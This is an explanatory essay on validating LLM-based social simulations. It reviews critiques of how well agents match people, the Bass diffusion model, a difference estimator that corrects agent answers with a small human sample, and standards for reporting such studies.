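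Larooij and Törnberg think validation is the field's central problem and remains unsolved. In their April 2025 preprint, they reviewed 35 papers and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the output was believable. Their strongest point is that even careful comparisons often test the wrong thing. Researchers typically simulate a social network to study its algorithms, but then check whether the agents' posts resemble real posts. That resemblance is little evidence about an algorithm's effects if the algorithm does not use the style of the posts. The relevant behavior is when users react to each other and how the platform responds. The published version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), makes the same criticism of measures that are only loosely connected to the mechanism.

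One reply is that this is a fault in how researchers use the method, which they can correct by comparing the effect they care about with human data. Li and colleagues did this for added posts, but not for the intervention they ended up favouring. Practice may also be better than the preprint suggests. Larooij and Törnberg wrote that none of the studies they reviewed had adequately tested how much its results depended on the settings, whereas *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* found tests in 20 of 21 studies, though only partial ones in nine of them. The two reviews cover different papers and apply different standards.

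*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* proposes limiting the claims researchers make from simulations. When agents vary too little, researchers should describe general patterns in the group and avoid exact percentages or stories about individual agents. If the agents' average is also wrong, even those patterns may not apply to people.

The argument rests on the fact that only some group patterns require variety among individuals. Schelling's segregated board appears even when every counter follows the same rule. Variety can matter, however, in a threshold model, a type that the sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced in 1978. In one such model, each of 100 residents will sign a petition once a certain number of others have signed. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first resident signs, which prompts the second, and eventually everybody signs. If every resident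 instead has the average of those thresholds, 49.5, nobody signs. Of the nine studies in the review whose questions depended heavily on variety, only four compared both the average and the spread with human evidence.

However, a claim about a general pattern can be unreliable even if it includes no percentages. For example, a simulation may show that news at the top of the feed gets the most engagement, but much of that effect may come from the order of text in the prompt.

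Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, object to language-model agents on different grounds. A good model simplifies the world so that researchers can see what causes what, and these agents add detail instead. Their example is the Bass model of how a new product spreads. If a share $F$ of the population has already adopted the product, the share that adopts it next is

$$f = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

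where $p$ is the influence of advertising and $q$ is the influence of other people. With $p$ = 0.01, $q$ = 0.15 and 40 per cent already using the product, another 4.2 per cent of the population adopts it in the next step. Doubling $q$ raises this to 7.8 per cent, so a researcher can see exactly what word of mouth contributes.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with conversations between agents such as Novy, who loves technology, and Stony, who distrusts it. A step often represents a year, so one short chat has to stand for a year of influence. Without guidance, the agents may talk about something unrelated, such as the weather. If the prompt tells them to decide by counting how many friends have adopted the product, the conversation becomes unnecessary. If adoption turns out too slow, there is no $q$ to raise, so the researcher can only rewrite the prompts without knowing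 whether that will help.

This is a serious objection to using agents to study the spread of a product, where the Bass model, a two-number formula, already works well. The objection is weaker for persuasion studies, because the Bass model contains no arguments and so can't be used to test which one works. Zeng and colleagues themselves list small-scale persuasion among the topics that suit language-model agents. Researchers can also keep adjustable numbers in the design, such as the number of news posts in a feed or the force of an argument in the Bayesian persuadee.

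*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* treats explaining social patterns as the method's main purpose, whereas Zeng and colleagues rate explanation as its weakest use. Zeng and colleagues have the better case when the explanation depends on what happens inside the language model, because nobody can adjust the model one part at a time. But when it depends on something outside the model, such as who sees whose posts, researchers can change that one thing and observe the result.

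### Correcting agents with a small human sample

A researcher who can afford only a few human participants can combine their data with simulated data. Anthis and colleagues mention this kind of joint analysis, citing Broska and colleagues (2025). The simplest method, which statisticians call a difference estimator, is to use the human sample to estimate the agents' average error, then subtract that error from the average result of a much larger simulation.

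Suppose the city has survey profiles of 10,000 residents, and a program creates an agent from each profile. The researcher also draws 200 other residents at random from the same population and asks them about the charge. The program creates an agent for each of these people too, without giving it the person's answer. The estimate of average support is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i - s'_i\right)$$

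Here $s_j$ is the answer of agent $j$ in the large simulation of $N$ = 10,000 agents. For each of the $n$ = 200 people, $h_i$ is the person's answer and $s'_i$ is the answer of the agent playing that person.

Suppose the 10,000 agents average 52, the 200 people average 44, and those people's agents average 51. The agents are then 7 points too supportive (51 − 44), so the corrected estimate is 52 − 7 = 45. This is 1 point above the human average because the 200 people's agents were 1 point less supportive than agents in general, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many opponents.

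The correction removes a constant error of any size, but it does not always make the estimate more precise. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{h-s}^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the agents' answers and $\sigma_{h-s}$ is that of the differences between people and their agents. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 and agents' answers one of 20. The 200 people alone give a standard error of 1.77 points. If the correlation between people and their agents is 0.8, the differences have a standard deviation of 15 and the standard error falls to 1.08, which would otherwise require about 536 people. If the correlation is only 0.3, the standard error rises to 1.91, and the researcher would have done better to ignore the agents.

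A refined version multiplies all the simulated answers by a weight, so that poor agents count for less. With the best weight and a very large number of agents, $n$ people are worth as much as

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

people without agents, where $\rho$ is the correlation. For 200 people, that is 556 at a correlation of 0.8 but only 220 at 0.3.

To estimate the effect of a leaflet, the researcher applies the correction separately to the groups with and without the leaflet, then subtracts one result from the other. Agents may only slightly reduce the number of human participants needed here. If an agent's persona includes a person's starting opinion, the agent's final answer will often be similar to that person's, and the correlation will look high. But the researcher could adjust for the starting opinion directly, without a language model. The agents are worth including only if they improve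 on that adjustment, which requires predicting which people change their minds. The agents that Pohl and colleagues tested couldn't predict which arguments a particular person would find convincing.

The method also requires human answers for every intervention it corrects. The error for added news posts may be quite different from the error for posts at the top of the feed, so researchers cannot use a correction measured on one for the other.

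### What to report and what it permits

Researchers have no agreed standard for reporting these simulations, and the number of studies is growing fast. According to *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year. A position paper, *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, calls for shared benchmarks, open data and evaluation methods that other teams can repeat.

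Until a standard exists, a report should start with the exact claim and name the human comparison that supports it. It should give the average, the spread and the treatment effect for people and agents side by side, each with a margin of error. Readers also need to know who the human participants were, whether the same outcome was measured for people and agents, and whether the human results were public before the model's training ended.

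The report should also include the full prompts, the model version, the number of complete runs and any excluded agents. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticises studies that present a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism, with little information about how much the runs differed. It also helps to compare the agents with a simple baseline, such as ordinary people's guesses or a prediction that nobody will change their mind. If the agents do no better than the baseline, their match with human data means little. The report should include contradictory results from other studies too, because they may show where the finding stops applying.

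How much evidence a simulation needs depends on what the researcher wants to do with it.

| Evidence | Use it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program works and the conversations make sense | Piloting a human study | Finding a confusing question before real shop owners see it |
| The result survives a robustness audit | Generating hypotheses about people | Proposing that an exemption will win over shop owners |
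| Simulated effects have matched human effects in several similar experiments | Making rough estimates and choosing what to test next | Picking the best 3 of 30 leaflets for a human trial |
| A random human sample corrects the simulation of the same intervention | Estimating the effect, with a margin of error | Reporting how far one leaflet raises support in the city |
| Predictions made in advance have repeatedly been accurate for the same population, outcome and kind of intervention | Replacing some participants in further studies of that kind | Testing a small rewording of a leaflet on agents only |

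Anthis and colleagues consider simulations ready for piloting and exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm. They had not yet seen researchers publicly register simulated predictions before collecting human data, and they encourage this practice alongside forecasts from human experts. Registration would stop researchers from adjusting a prompt until it reproduced a known result, and would make it harder to leave failed predictions unpublished.

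For added posts, the news-feed study reaches the third row at most, and its only comparison with human data is on a different outcome. For posts at the top of the feed, it supports a hypothesis that would be fairly inexpensive to test.

Replacing participants is hardest to justify in some of the cases where it would be most useful, such as studying policies that nobody can try out on a real population. Anthis and colleagues suggest checking parts of such a simulation through smaller human studies. For example, a city could test whether agents respond as residents do to a leaflet, a price rise and a neighbour's complaint. Even if all three responses matched, the simulation could still be wrong about what happens when residents experience these things together and talk about them for a year.
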